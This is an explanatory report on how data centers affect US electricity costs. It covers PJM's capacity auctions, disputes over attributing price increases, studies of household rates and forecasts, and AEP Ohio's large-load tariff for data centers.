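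Texas is asking for disclosure before it connects new data centers. Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of all data centers seeking a grid connection (Texas Governor's Office, *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit*, 2026). Companies must disclose their tax breaks, expected power and water use, cooling technology and owners. The main Texas grid operator had requests for more than 474 GW, over five times the state's record peak demand, and about 90% of the new requests came from data centers. Two months earlier, Abbott had said he wanted data centers to pay for their own electric infrastructure and add to the state's power supply, the Fort Worth Star-Telegram reported.

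In July, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused permits for up to a year for data centers drawing 50 MW or more, so that the state could write rules to protect ratepayers, the environment and the grid. Carlo Scissura, who leads the New York Building Congress, a construction industry group, agreed that the state needs guardrails but called a blanket moratorium "the wrong tool" in the group's *Statement on New York State Imposing a Moratorium on Data Centers* (2026).

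Local officials who want conditions on data centers also want to keep the final decision. John Smith, a commissioner in Hampden Township, Pennsylvania, said the township had already written its own protections on energy costs, the environment and transparency. He welcomed Shapiro's order as an added layer of protection that still lets the township decide. *How to Use Your Community's Data Center Moratorium* (Jackson and Bernard, 2026) collects 17 public guides that can help officials who have no protections in place. The guide from Cuyahoga County, Ohio, lists questions to ask developers and warns that "technology park" on an application may mean a data center.

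### What "paying their own way" means

Supporters increasingly use the same language as those who want conditions. After the White House announced a new version of its electricity cost pledge in July, the Data Center Coalition's *DCC Statement on Ratepayer Protection Pledge 2.0* (2026) described the industry as committed to "paying our full energy costs." Build American AI praised Abbott for making companies pay for what they consume. Bair and McGarvey endorsed Shapiro's terms.

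The disagreement is over which costs count. Under a narrow definition, a data center pays for the electricity it uses and the lines that connect it. A broader definition adds the higher prices everyone else pays when new demand makes power scarce. Bowring uses the broader definition, so he says companies cannot keep the White House pledge under PJM's current rules, however sincere they are.

They also disagree about how strict the terms should be. Bair advises communities to ask for what they need, such as money for schools, "instead of being just a blunt 'no.'" According to Levy, unions have opposed proposed standards in Illinois that included requiring data centers to supply their own energy, which is close to what the market monitor demands. They also fought an attempt to end Virginia's sales tax exemption. The building trades don't speak for all unions, however. About half a dozen leaders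 of other unions stood with Senator Bernie Sanders in April when he called for a national moratorium, Bloomberg Law reported in *Labor Unions Divided Over Data Center Construction, AI Use*.

| Question | Opponents | Supporters | Those who want conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity bills | Data centers raise them | Steady demand spreads fixed costs and can lower them | Data centers must pay every cost they cause, including new power plants |
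| Water | Large sites threaten local supplies | Newer cooling uses little | Set conservation rules and make operators report their use |
| Taxes | Companies take tax breaks and give little back | Revenue pays for schools and roads, or goes to another town | Tie tax breaks to binding terms |
| Who decides | Residents, with the power to ban or pause | State and local officials, but without blanket bans | Local governments approve projects, and states enforce minimum terms |

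## What data centers added to electricity costs in the thirteen-state PJM grid

The best evidence that data centers raise electricity bills comes from PJM's capacity charges, which pay power plants to be available in a future year. PJM buys most of its capacity at auction, and the price rose more than ninefold between the auctions for 2024/25 and 2025/26. It has stayed high since. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers. Others agree that prices are too high but put more of the blame on PJM's own rules.

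### How the auction works

Each auction covers a delivery year, which runs from June to the following May. PJM goes through four steps.

1. It forecasts the year's peak demand. PJM (2026) explained in a presentation that it treats data centers separately. It takes their past use out of the historical record, projects everyone else's demand, and then adds data centers back in, both those already running and those it expects.
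2. It adds a reserve. PJM wants to run short of power on no more than one day in ten years, and for 2028/29 that requires capacity 20% above the forecast peak.
3. Owners of power plants offer their capacity at a price. Customers can also offer to cut their use when the grid is under strain. PJM counts most plants at less than their full size, to allow for the chance that they will be unavailable when needed.
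4. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and works upward. Every accepted plant receives the same clearing price, even if its owner offered to take less.

When supply falls short of the target, the price PJM pays for each megawatt rises with the size of the shortfall, up to a cap.

A small increase in the forecast can therefore be expensive. Suppose a grid needs 100 gigawatts, and plants offer exactly that much at $100 or less per megawatt-day (one megawatt available for one day) and another 5 gigawatts at $300. The price is $100, and a year's capacity costs $3.65 billion. If the forecast then adds 4 gigawatts of data centers, PJM has to accept some of the $300 offers and pay every plant $300. The total cost more than triples to about $11.4 billion, although data centers make up less than 4% of the demand.

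PJM held the latest auction about 23 months before the delivery year, instead of the usual three years or more. The forecast therefore sets the price before many of the data centers it includes have been built. Customers start paying when the delivery year begins, whether or not those data centers have opened.

PJM bills utilities and other suppliers for capacity according to their customers' share of demand in the five summer hours when demand on the grid is highest, as Liu (2026) explains in *PJM capacity auction opens December 9*. At the highest price allowed in the December auction, a data center drawing a steady 100 MW would owe about $12.3 million a year. If a planned data center never opens, it has no demand to bill, so other customers pay for the capacity PJM bought for it.

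Local opposition adds to this risk. In July, the credit rating agency Morningstar DBRS said that community resistance had made data center growth harder to predict and that some major projects had been canceled, Utility Dive reported.

### Prices, the cap and the shortfall

The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). "Base residual auction" is the formal name for the main capacity auction.

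| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Capacity bought, at that price | Reserve obtained | Reserve target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

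The ninefold increase is exaggerated because it is measured from 2024/25, when the capacity price was the lowest in at least seven years. The 2025/26 price was 64% higher than the 2018/19 price of $164.77, which is still a large increase.

Prices stopped rising because of the cap. The cap and a floor have applied since the 2026/27 auction, and the price has reached the cap every time. PJM estimated that without the cap, the price in the latest auction would have been $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago, and the total would have been $29.7 billion instead of $16.4 billion. These figures are approximate because sellers might have made different offers without a cap.

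The same simulation suggests that PJM would have obtained only 77 MW more capacity at a higher price, because it was already buying 99% of what owners offered. In the longer term, a high price is supposed to persuade companies to build plants, and PJM warns that a cap can discourage them.

For 2028/29, PJM needed 156,013 MW of capacity, after discounting plants for the risk that they will be unavailable. It obtained 149,182 MW, including what some utilities supply outside the auction. The shortfall of about 6,800 MW was slightly larger than in the previous auction, and it means PJM would run the grid with thinner reserves and a greater risk of shortages.

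### What the price means for a household

For a household that accounts for 3 kilowatts (0.003 MW) of peak demand, capacity costs about 9 cents a day, or $2.60 a month, at a price of $28.92 per megawatt-day. At $325, it costs about 98 cents a day, or $30 a month, an increase of about $27 a month.

Some households pay less. PJM cautions that the $16.4 billion is not the total cost to customers, because the auction price doesn't apply to power that suppliers generate themselves or have already bought under contract. For example, a utility that owns enough plants pays the high price for its customers but also receives it for its plants.

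The example fits New Jersey better than a state where utilities own most of their power plants. New Jersey buys its capacity through PJM's markets, so its customers are fully exposed to the capacity price, according to *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the state's utility regulator. Average electricity bills there rose by roughly 17 to 20% in 2025, which the report attributes partly to capacity prices.

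### The market monitor's estimate

The market monitor estimates how much data centers added to costs by rerunning each auction without their demand and subtracting that total from the actual one.

Joseph Bowring, the monitor's president, told Utility Dive that data centers were responsible for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in the latest auction, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, they were responsible for $29.4 billion of $63.6 billion, or 46%. The price cap limits these figures because data centers can't push the price above it.

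The estimate covers data centers that have been running for years as well as those in the forecast, so it measures more than the effect of the AI boom. It also includes the capacity charges that data centers pay themselves. For the household above, data centers would therefore account for somewhat less than 38% (about $11) of the $30 a month.

The rerun also assumes that everything else would have stayed the same. Without data centers, capacity would have been cheaper, and some owners might have closed plants that they kept open, which would have pushed the price back up. On the other hand, the estimate covers only capacity, and Bowring says that data centers have also raised the cost of energy and transmission. The $29.4 billion is better understood as a rough measure of how sensitive the auction is to data centers than as the amount they added to household bills.

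Another figure from the monitor looks much smaller. Data centers accounted for 9% of PJM's wholesale costs in 2026, Howland reported in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs* (2026) in August. It does not contradict the 46%, because the two are shares of different totals:

- The 9% is a share of all wholesale costs, including energy and transmission, which came to $56.7 billion for the year so far.
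- The 46% is a share of capacity charges alone, over four delivery years that end in May 2029. Customers had paid only a small part of those charges by August.

The two percentages are easy to confuse, partly because total wholesale costs also rose by 46% in 2026. That increase has several causes and does not measure data centers' share.

### How much of the first jump was load growth

Energy and Environmental Economics (E3) is the firm behind the Data Center Coalition's report on rising bills. Its *Are Data Centers Driving Up Electricity Rates?* (2026) attributes about half of the jump, from $28.92 to $269.92, to growth in demand. It attributes the rest to changes in the market's rules, power plant retirements, lower ratings for plants that burn fossil fuels, and other limits on supply. When a plant's rating falls, PJM counts it as less capacity.

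E3 says it wrote the report independently, and the result doesn't especially favor the coalition's members. Half of the jump is still about $120 per megawatt-day, or roughly $11 a month for the household above. But that half covers growth in all demand, so data centers' part must be smaller unless other customers' demand was flat or falling.

E3 and the monitor also measured different things. E3 explained the change from one auction to the next, so it didn't count data centers already in the earlier forecast as a cause. The monitor removed all data centers and measured the effect on the total.

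A deeper problem is that the monitor's method can attribute the same price increase to more than one cause. Suppose the example grid had 2 gigawatts of cheap capacity to spare. Either new data centers needing 2 gigawatts or the retirement of 2 gigawatts of cheap plants would use up the spare capacity but leave the price at $100. If both happened, PJM would have to turn to the $300 offers. Removing the data centers would bring the price back to $100, so the monitor's method would attribute the entire increase to them, but it would also attribute the entire increase to the retirements. When supply is tight, the shares assigned to different causes can add up to more than 100%, and no calculation can fully separate them.

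### Criticism of PJM's rules

State consumer advocates initially blamed PJM for the jump. In a 2024 complaint to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, the Joint Consumer Advocates, a group of six state offices, argued that prices had set records even though supply was adequate. PJM's own figures partly support this, since the 2025/26 auction secured a reserve above its target. Three of the offices later asked FERC to order a rerun, which they said could return more than $5 billion to customers. They objected that PJM's results left out existing plants and that its rules let large suppliers use their market power, Utility Dive reported.

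PJM has since changed its rules for some plants that it pays to stay open for reliability. In the latest auction, it entered some of them at a price of zero, and it will credit the revenue to customers. Prices still reached the cap, so the old rules can't explain why capacity remains so expensive, whatever they contributed to the first jump.

A more lasting criticism is that high prices have led to few new plants. The latest auction brought in 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Offers from customers willing to cut their electricity use fell slightly. Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy said the system delivers neither of the things PJM needs most and warned of "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*).

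Lahvis and colleagues explain why builders have not responded. Each auction guarantees a price for only one year, while a power plant takes decades to pay off. Developers also face slow permits, equipment shortages and much higher costs for gas plants. They don't know how many data centers will arrive or what rules PJM will use in the next auction. Similarly, PJM stated in May that its current market cannot secure enough capacity.

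The New Jersey report still calls data centers the primary driver of the current risk of shortages and recommends that they bear the costs and risks of serving them. PJM expects peak summer demand to grow from 156 gigawatts in 2026 to 183 gigawatts by 2030, largely because of data centers. Slow construction would matter much less without that growth.

The research firm SemiAnalysis puts more of the blame on PJM. In *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), its analysts say they spent six months rebuilding the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and of what kind. They estimated that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its version of the model to clients, so it has an interest in finding PJM's inadequate. Its estimate and the monitor's could both be right,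 because an error that makes PJM buy too much capacity costs more when data centers have already used up the cheap supply.

Critics of the design disagree about how to fix it. Greene and Willey (2026) argue in *The capacity market crisis is a design problem* that PJM came to depend too much on short-term prices, but they defend competition itself. The utility company Exelon has asked FERC to order a "prompt" auction, Howland reported in *Exelon, Invenergy complaints at FERC seek capacity market changes* (2026). PJM would hold this auction much closer to the delivery year, when it would know better which data centers were really coming. But that would leave too little time to build a plant in response to the price, so a prompt auction would do more to reduce uncertainty in the forecast than to relieve the shortage.

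### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM at first intended to leave new data centers out of its next auction, which covers June 2029 to May 2030. In August, PJM (2026) told state legislators that it would exclude any large new customers beyond those in the 2028/29 forecast. Maryland's consumer advocate, David Lapp, then asked for flexibility to adjust the forecast further as new information came in.

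PJM's chief executive, David Mills (2026), declined. He wrote that projects unlikely to open in time would already drop out under PJM's plan. He also argued that a lower forecast would not reduce bills, because only a substantial cut would bring the price below the cap.

FERC rejected a related proposal in October, according to Liu, and PJM withdrew its plan to exclude the new data centers from its forecast. The December auction would therefore go ahead with them included. PJM had already delayed a separate backstop auction for extra supply after FERC approved only part of it, as Howland reported in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’* (2026).

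On November 25, PJM's board refused the request from state advocates and the market monitor to postpone the auction. Its chairwoman, Paula Conboy, wrote that the date had been set for two years and that a late change would disrupt the market, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). She called the price cap an important safeguard and warned that removing data centers could leave PJM with too little capacity.

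In October 2024, PJM backed postponing an auction for about six months while it dealt with a complaint from environmental and consumer groups, the American Public Power Association reported. That precedent weakens the claim that the schedule can't move, although the 2026 request came much closer to the start of bidding.

Advocates from Maryland, Delaware, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Ohio took the dispute to FERC on November 27. They want PJM to remove large data centers from the forecast, buy capacity for them separately and keep the cap for everyone else. They cite the monitor's estimate that the auction as planned would add $5 billion to $10 billion in costs tied to data centers. PJM answered that every forecast is uncertain and that FERC could not decide on a "sweeping change" in an emergency case.

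Much of the disagreement is about how much demand PJM would remove from its forecast. The advocates point out that the cap limits the price of each megawatt but not the number of megawatts PJM buys. In the latest auction, though, PJM bought nearly everything on offer and was still 6.8 gigawatts short. If supply is equally tight in December, a modest cut to the forecast would change neither the price nor the amount bought, as Mills argued. His argument is a good answer to Lapp's August request but a weak one to the advocates' November complaint, which seeks the removal of all large data centers. That could bring the price well below the cap.

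As of December 4, FERC had not ruled on the requested delay. It gave parties until December 17 to respond to the complaint, two days after bidding closes, and turned down the advocates' request for a shorter deadline. Unless FERC intervenes, bidding will open on December 9 and PJM will publish the results on December 22. The advocates fear that FERC action after that would come too late, because legal precedent makes it hard to rerun an auction or order refunds.

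The price must be between $181.91 and $337.83 per megawatt-day, or about $17 to $31 a month for the household with a 3-kilowatt share of the peak. At the cap, its capacity charge would be only about a dollar a month more than at the 2028/29 price. Without enough supply in PJM to let the price fall, the household would miss out on a reduction of up to $13 a month.

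## Whether data centers have raised household electricity rates

Data centers probably did not raise the average American household's electricity rate between 2015 and 2024, and they may have lowered it slightly. The evidence comes from state averages, which can hide local increases, and it stops before PJM's high capacity prices reached customers in June 2025. Forecasts show data centers pushing costs up over the next few years, but estimates of the increase vary widely.

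### When a new customer lowers rates

A utility's average rate is roughly its total cost divided by the kilowatt-hours it sells. A data center therefore lowers rates if serving it costs less per kilowatt-hour than the existing average, and raises them if it costs more. EPRI's *Win-Win Watts* (2026) stresses that the cost of serving a data center must include any new power plants and lines, as well as fuel.

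Suppose a utility sells 10 billion kWh a year at an average cost of 15 cents, or $1.5 billion in total. A data center then buys another 1 billion kWh, and everyone pays the same average rate.

- If the utility has spare capacity and can serve the data center for 8 cents per kWh, the average falls to 14.4 cents. A home that uses 900 kWh a month saves about $6.
- If the utility has to build expensive plants and the cost is 20 cents per kWh, the average rises to 15.5 cents. The same home pays about $4 more.

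Where utilities buy power in a market, rates can rise even if the data center itself is cheap to serve. Suppose serving it costs 8 cents per kWh, as in the first case, but the extra demand adds 1 cent per kWh to the price of the 10 billion kWh the utility was already buying. The higher price adds $100 million to the utility's costs, the average rises to 15.3 cents per kWh, and the home pays about $2.50 more. PJM's capacity auction can have this effect.

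Watten and colleagues, whose working paper NetChoice cites, expect new demand to lower rates in nearly all of the country as long as utilities can build what they need. Wholesale power in the Northeast averaged about 4 cents per kWh from 2014 to 2016, while customers there paid more than 10 cents. The researchers estimate that a new gas plant adds less than 4 cents in fixed costs, even after a recent 60% jump in construction costs, so the total of about 8 cents is still below the average rate. But they acknowledge that in a market region where construction can't keep up, customers also pay more for electricity from existing plants.

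### EPRI's estimate for 2015 to 2024

Comparing electricity rates in states with many data centers to rates in states with few would be misleading, because developers may choose states where they expect power to stay cheap. Low rates there could be the reason the data centers came rather than a result of their arrival.

To get around this, Watten and colleagues needed what economists call an instrumental variable, in this case something that drew data centers to some states but had no other effect on electricity prices. They chose the 1947 plan for the interstate highway system, because fiber-optic cables tend to follow interstates and data centers locate near fiber. They used the length of planned highway in each state to predict its data center growth, after adjusting for population and economic output. Then they tested whether residential rates were higher or lower where predicted growth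 was larger.

The data cover 48 states over ten years. For every 10% increase in a state's data center capacity, residential rates fell by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average residential customer's state. This implies that rates ended up 6% lower than they would have been without that growth, a saving of about $10 on a monthly bill of $155.

The study is better evidence that data centers did not raise rates than that they cut them by 6%. The 6% figure applies an estimate from the whole decade to the last few years. Using only data from 2019 to 2024 halves the effect, to about $5 a month. A test based on year-to-year changes found no effect, which the researchers interpret as a sign that savings take time to appear. Simple comparisons that did not use the highway plan found reductions close to zero.

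Another statistical problem is that the highway plan predicts data center growth only weakly, with an F-statistic of 7.8, when researchers usually want at least 10. A weak instrument can make a result look more certain than it is. Watten and colleagues therefore used the Anderson-Rubin test, which remains valid when the instrument is weak. With that test, they estimated that doubling data center capacity lowered rates by between 1.4% and 12.1%, a wide range that still excludes an increase. For 2019 to 2024 alone, the F-statistic was higher, at 21.6.

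The test can't show that the highway plan affected electricity rates only through data centers. Highway mileage also reflects a state's size and geography, which could affect the cost of its power lines. The researchers compared states within the same region to reduce this risk, but they could not also adjust for each state's permanent characteristics because the plan does not change over time.

The method can also miss an increase that states share, such as higher wholesale prices across PJM, because it compares states with each other. Watten and colleagues looked for effects from neighboring states, but the highway plan was too poor a predictor to give a useful answer. They left out national effects, such as higher gas prices, which they expect were small. And a state's average rate can fall while one utility's customers pay more for an expensive upgrade.

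The utilities that fund EPRI benefit when demand grows, which is a reason to examine the paper's method closely. The paper describes the method in enough detail for readers to do so.

The age of the EPRI study's data is a more important limitation. The energy news outlet Latitude Media notes that at the end of 2024, the grid still had excess capacity and generation costs were falling. National residential rates had roughly followed inflation since 2019, but in 2025 they jumped by 6%, more than twice the rate of inflation. The study does not show whether data centers contributed to that jump.

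### Evidence from other studies

Wiser, Barbose and colleagues (2026), from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle Group, found that states where total electricity demand grew faster generally had smaller price increases between 2019 and 2024. According to EPRI, they found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with a price drop of about 0.6 cents per kWh after inflation. The link was weaker for residential rates.

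This is only a correlation, and part of it has little to do with data centers. Large customers may choose states with cheap power. Rooftop solar also affects the comparison, because homes that make their own electricity buy less from the utility, which leaves more of its fixed costs to other customers. The Berkeley team estimated that rooftop solar and similar systems raised average prices by up to 2 cents per kWh in a few states, including California. In those states, these systems both held down sales and raised prices.

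The laboratory's latest update, *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), covers prices through 2025. E3's full report for the Data Center Coalition, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (Beer, Chan and colleagues, 2026), concludes that growing demand is still linked to lower rates except in PJM. The exception is consistent with PJM's shortage of capacity.

By contrast, the working paper *The Local Economic Effects of Data Center Entry* (2026) found a small average increase in electricity rates across a subset of counties, according to Beer and colleagues. The paper, by Daniel Yue and Yiyang Zeng of Georgia Tech, compares changes in jobs, wages and electricity prices in counties that got a data center with changes in counties that had not gotten one.

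Comparing counties can understate a data center's effect on electricity rates because, as E3 points out, utility territories often cover several counties. If a data center raises costs for the whole utility, rates also rise in neighboring counties that the researchers may be using for comparison. The Georgia Tech result is early evidence that some local increases don't show up in state averages, but it doesn't show how large those increases are in places with the biggest AI data centers.

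The New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026), a research group at Rutgers University, found that monthly residential bills were about $2.09 higher in ZIP codes with a data center, on an average bill of about $164. When the lab compared only ZIP codes that had similar bills before the data center opened, the difference fell to $0.90 and was no longer statistically significant. Because utilities spread their costs over whole service territories, this comparison would show almost no difference even if data centers had raised everyone's bills.

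Beer and colleagues reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers have subsidized data centers in the past. They cite an E3 study of Amazon data centers in four utility territories, which estimated that the sites paid an average of $3.4 million more than they cost to serve. The Data Center Coalition read the review before publication.

Even if the finding is correct, it leaves out the effect of data centers on market prices. Beer and colleagues acknowledge that higher wholesale prices can be passed on to all customers, although they expect the effect to fade as supply catches up.

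### What else raised rates

Much of the increase in household rates is ordinary inflation. Residential rates rose by 33% between 2019 and 2025, Utility Dive reported from the Berkeley update. After inflation, however, the average price across all types of customers was only 3% higher. National demand grew by about 6% over the same period, from 3,813 to 4,051 terawatt-hours, according to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*. (A terawatt-hour is a billion kWh.)

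Spending on transmission and distribution is the main cause of recent rate increases in many parts of the country. EPRI says utilities often spent the money replacing old equipment, so those costs would have risen even without data centers. Such work has also become more expensive, and Beer and colleagues point to inflation in labor, materials and financing.

Wildfires account for much of the increase in California, where average prices rose by nearly 40% between 2021 and 2024. Utilities there have spent heavily to keep their lines from starting fires. California had little data center growth relative to its demand. Virginia had the most, and its residential rates rose by about the national average.

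Higher natural gas prices are another cause of rising rates, because gas plants often set the wholesale price of electricity. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues at the research firm Rhodium Group also list storm repairs and policy changes, and conclude that the mix of causes varies by region and even by utility.

These causes can also make data centers' effect larger, because added demand can be more expensive to serve when fuel is scarce. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that data centers added $1 to $5 per megawatt-hour to the national wholesale electricity price in the summer of 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up natural gas prices. The same researchers put the effect at $0.50 to $2 in late 2025, even though there were many more data centers by then.

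### National forecasts

The forecasts measure different things, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

| Forecast | What it measures | Increase due to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| North Carolina State University and others, May 2026 | Power costs in 2030, including the effect of cryptocurrency mining | 6 to 29% nationally, up to 57% in some areas |
| Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, October 2026 | Wholesale prices in 2028 | 12.3% nationally |
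| Oregon State University and the National Laboratory of the Rockies, November 2026 | Residential costs in Texas from May to October, with the data centers announced for 2030 | 1.64 cents per kWh |

The highest figures come from a team led by Jeremiah Johnson at North Carolina State. The team's model calculates how the power system would expand to meet different levels of demand through 2030 (NC State University, 2026). AlphaGalileo's *New Study Looks at the Impact of Data Centers on Power Bills* gives the national range as 6 to 29%.

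Fortune (2026) reported that the 57% increase applies to the cost of generating electricity in Virginia. If generation makes up half of a household bill, that increase would raise the bill by just under 30%. If the national maximum of 29% also refers to generation, it would add about 15%, or $23 on a $155 monthly bill.

In August 2025, the team forecast an average increase of 8% nationally and up to 25% in northern Virginia, according to Axios' *Data centers will cause higher electricity prices, study finds* (2025). Its newer national range includes 8%, but the upper end is more than three times that. Economists at the Dallas Fed criticized the earlier work for assuming fixed growth rates instead of using data on individual sites.

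Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026) used site-by-site data for their own forecast. In *Processing Power*, they calculated which power plants would run in each hour if the cheapest available ones ran first, then repeated the calculation without data centers. They estimate that data centers had raised wholesale prices by 6.9% nationally by 2025, and by 15% in northern Virginia.

Wholesale power accounts for about half of the retail price, according to Kay, Kilian and Taylor's *Data center boom expected to raise electricity component of PCE inflation*. A 6.9% increase in wholesale prices therefore adds about 3.5% to a household's rate once utilities pass it on, or about $5 a month on a $155 bill. The 12.3% increase forecast for 2028 would add about $9.

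This result and EPRI's could both be correct. The Dallas model covers the cost of running power plants. It leaves out capacity charges and new power lines, which could make the total effect larger, and the spreading of fixed costs, which could make it smaller. Data centers may have raised wholesale prices through 2024 but reduced each household's share of fixed costs by a larger amount.

The Dallas forecast has fallen, while North Carolina State's has risen. In the March version, Kay and colleagues expected wholesale prices to rise by 20% by 2028 with moderate data center construction and by 50% in a high scenario. That version assumed the flow of power between regions would stay the same with or without data centers. The October version lets regions trade, so idle plants in one region can help serve data centers in another. This probably explains part of the drop in the forecast. It also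 means households in regions with few data centers share the cost.

All of these forecasts depend on how many data centers companies build and how heavily they use them. The Dallas economists found a published maximum power demand for only 62% of existing data centers and 50% of planned ones. They also warn that companies apply in several places for projects they intend to build only once. In their March forecast of inflation, they cut proposed capacity by 40% to allow for canceled projects and for sites that generate their own power. If only a quarter of the planned solar growth and none of the planned onshore wind came online, the smaller supply of power would nearly double data centers' effect on inflation in 2030.

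### The Texas forecast and a monthly bill

Data centers have had little effect on electricity prices in Texas so far. In the March version of their paper, Kay and colleagues estimated that data centers had added less than $1 per megawatt-hour (under 0.1 cents per kWh) to wholesale prices there, probably because Texas has added so much new supply. Prices could rise more if demand grows faster than new supply is built. The EIA, the federal energy statistics agency, modeled faster demand growth through 2027 and found that most regions could accommodate it, but that prices in Texas would rise noticeably.

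Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, traced how the cost of new data centers in Texas reaches households. They placed 371 projects, totaling 38.9 gigawatts, at their reported locations on a model of the Texas grid. They then used the model to find the cheapest combination of new power plants and transmission lines to serve them.

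With data centers, the average wholesale electricity price rose from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour, which adds 1.12 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs. The grid also needed $32.4 billion in transmission upgrades. Data centers would pay about 30% of the annual cost, and the rest would add 0.52 cents per kilowatt-hour for households. The total increase is 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, 68% of it from higher wholesale prices.

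A home that uses 900 kWh a month, close to the national average, would pay about $15 more a month. A home that uses 1,500 kWh in a hot month would pay about $25 more. The model covers only May through October, so multiplying these amounts by 12 would not give a reliable annual cost.

If developers could build gas plants beside the data centers, the increase would fall to 0.92 cents per kWh, or about $8 a month for the 900-kWh home. Most of the savings would come from lower wholesale prices, since power would not have to travel over crowded lines. But neighbors would then live near a power plant as well as a data center. The savings would also shrink if building at those sites cost more than building at existing plants.

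The 1.64-cent estimate applies if companies build every announced project and connect it to the grid. About 8 of the 38.9 gigawatts were already operating, but many of the other projects may never open. Zhou and colleagues found that with only a quarter of the announced demand, the wholesale part would fall only from 1.12 to 0.67 cents per kWh, because prices in their model have to cover the cost of new capacity even when the grid needs little of it.

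The headline figure also depends on the weather. It uses 2023 weather, and the weather of other recent years gives increases of 1.28 to 2.26 cents. When the researchers modeled the way Texas raises prices as its reserves run low, the wholesale part of the increase alone reached 2.34 to 2.89 cents in four of the five years they tested. However, their total counts only new costs and doesn't credit households for what data centers would pay toward the existing grid, which is where EPRI expects the savings to come from. Zhou and colleagues describe the results as estimates under specific assumptions, not forecasts of actual bills.

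Households might not see the increase right away. Many Texans buy electricity on fixed-price contracts, so retailers would absorb higher costs until those contracts came up for renewal.

### The 267% figure

Opponents often say that electricity prices near data centers have risen by 267%. The number comes from Bloomberg News' *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring* (2025), which analyzed wholesale prices at thousands of points on the grid. It found that wholesale electricity in some areas near data centers cost as much as 267% more than it had five years earlier.

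The 267% figure is the largest increase in the analysis, not the average, and it covers only the wholesale part of a household's rate. Suppose a home pays 14 cents per kWh, of which 3 cents is for wholesale electricity. A 267% increase would raise the wholesale part to 11 cents and the full rate to 22 cents, an increase of 57%. Few households would see even that increase from one expensive location, because utilities usually average their costs over a whole service territory.

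Starting from 2020 also makes the increase look larger. Wholesale prices were low across much of the country that year because the pandemic had reduced demand and natural gas was unusually cheap. They would have risen afterward even without new data centers.

Bloomberg's analysis shows where prices rose, but it does not separate the effect of data centers from that of gas prices, congested lines and other causes. The Dallas Fed tried to isolate that effect in northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, and estimated it at 15%.

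## Rules meant to make data centers pay their own power costs

A utility often has to build power lines and substations for a data center before it opens. If the data center then uses less power than its owner promised, or closes early, other customers can end up paying for the unused equipment. Large-load tariffs, special utility terms for very big customers, reduce that risk. They can't stop data centers from raising market prices across a region. PJM's plans to address that wider problem ran into trouble with federal regulators in the fall of 2026.

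Suppose a utility spends $50 million a year on lines for a 500 MW data center and recovers the money through a charge on each megawatt of demand. If the data center uses only 250 MW, it pays $25 million, and the utility has to recover the other $25 million from its other customers.

Central Ohio faced this risk on a large scale. Demand there peaked at about 4,000 MW in 2023. The local utility, AEP Ohio, had signed contracts that would add 4,400 MW by 2030, nearly all of it for data centers. More than 50 other customers had asked for a further 30,000 MW without signing anything. These figures come from the state regulator's order on AEP Ohio's tariff, which Walmart (2025) attached to a filing in a Florida rate case.

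AEP Ohio stopped taking new data center requests in central Ohio in March 2023. An internal study that summer found that adding more load without major upgrades could cause blackouts. The company conceded that much of the 30,000 MW of requested load might never appear, and said it needed a way to find out how much demand to build for.

### AEP Ohio's tariff, clause by clause

In July 2025 the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) ordered AEP Ohio to adopt a tariff for data centers and lift its moratorium. The main terms below come from the order and from *Data Center Tariff*, AEP Ohio's guide for applicants.

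| Clause | Terms | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate customer class | New data centers of 25 MW or more, and expansions of that size | Sets terms for data centers without changing those for factories |
| Study fee | $10,000 to $100,000, plus proof that the developer controls the site | Discourages speculative requests |
| Construction agreement | The developer repays all construction costs if it cancels, or delays by more than 12 months | Covers projects that never open |
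| Contract length | Up to four years to reach full demand, then eight more years | Gives the utility time to recover its costs |
| Minimum payment | For the largest sites, at least 85% of reserved capacity | Covers sites that use less than promised |
| Deposit | Half of the minimum charges for the whole contract, unless the customer has strong credit and enough cash | Covers bankruptcy |
| Exit fee | Three years of minimum charges, available only five years after the startup period | Covers sites that close early |

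Under AEP Ohio's tariff, a data center that reserves 500 MW must pay for at least 85% of that, or 425 MW, once the startup period is over. If it uses only 250 MW, AEP Ohio still bills it as if it used 425 MW, 70% more than its real demand.

At an illustrative charge of $10 per kilowatt per month, the data center owes $4.25 million a month instead of $2.5 million, or an extra $21 million a year for capacity it doesn't use. The minimum applies only to charges based on demand, so the data center doesn't have to buy electricity it doesn't need. Other customers could still have to pay for the last 75 MW.

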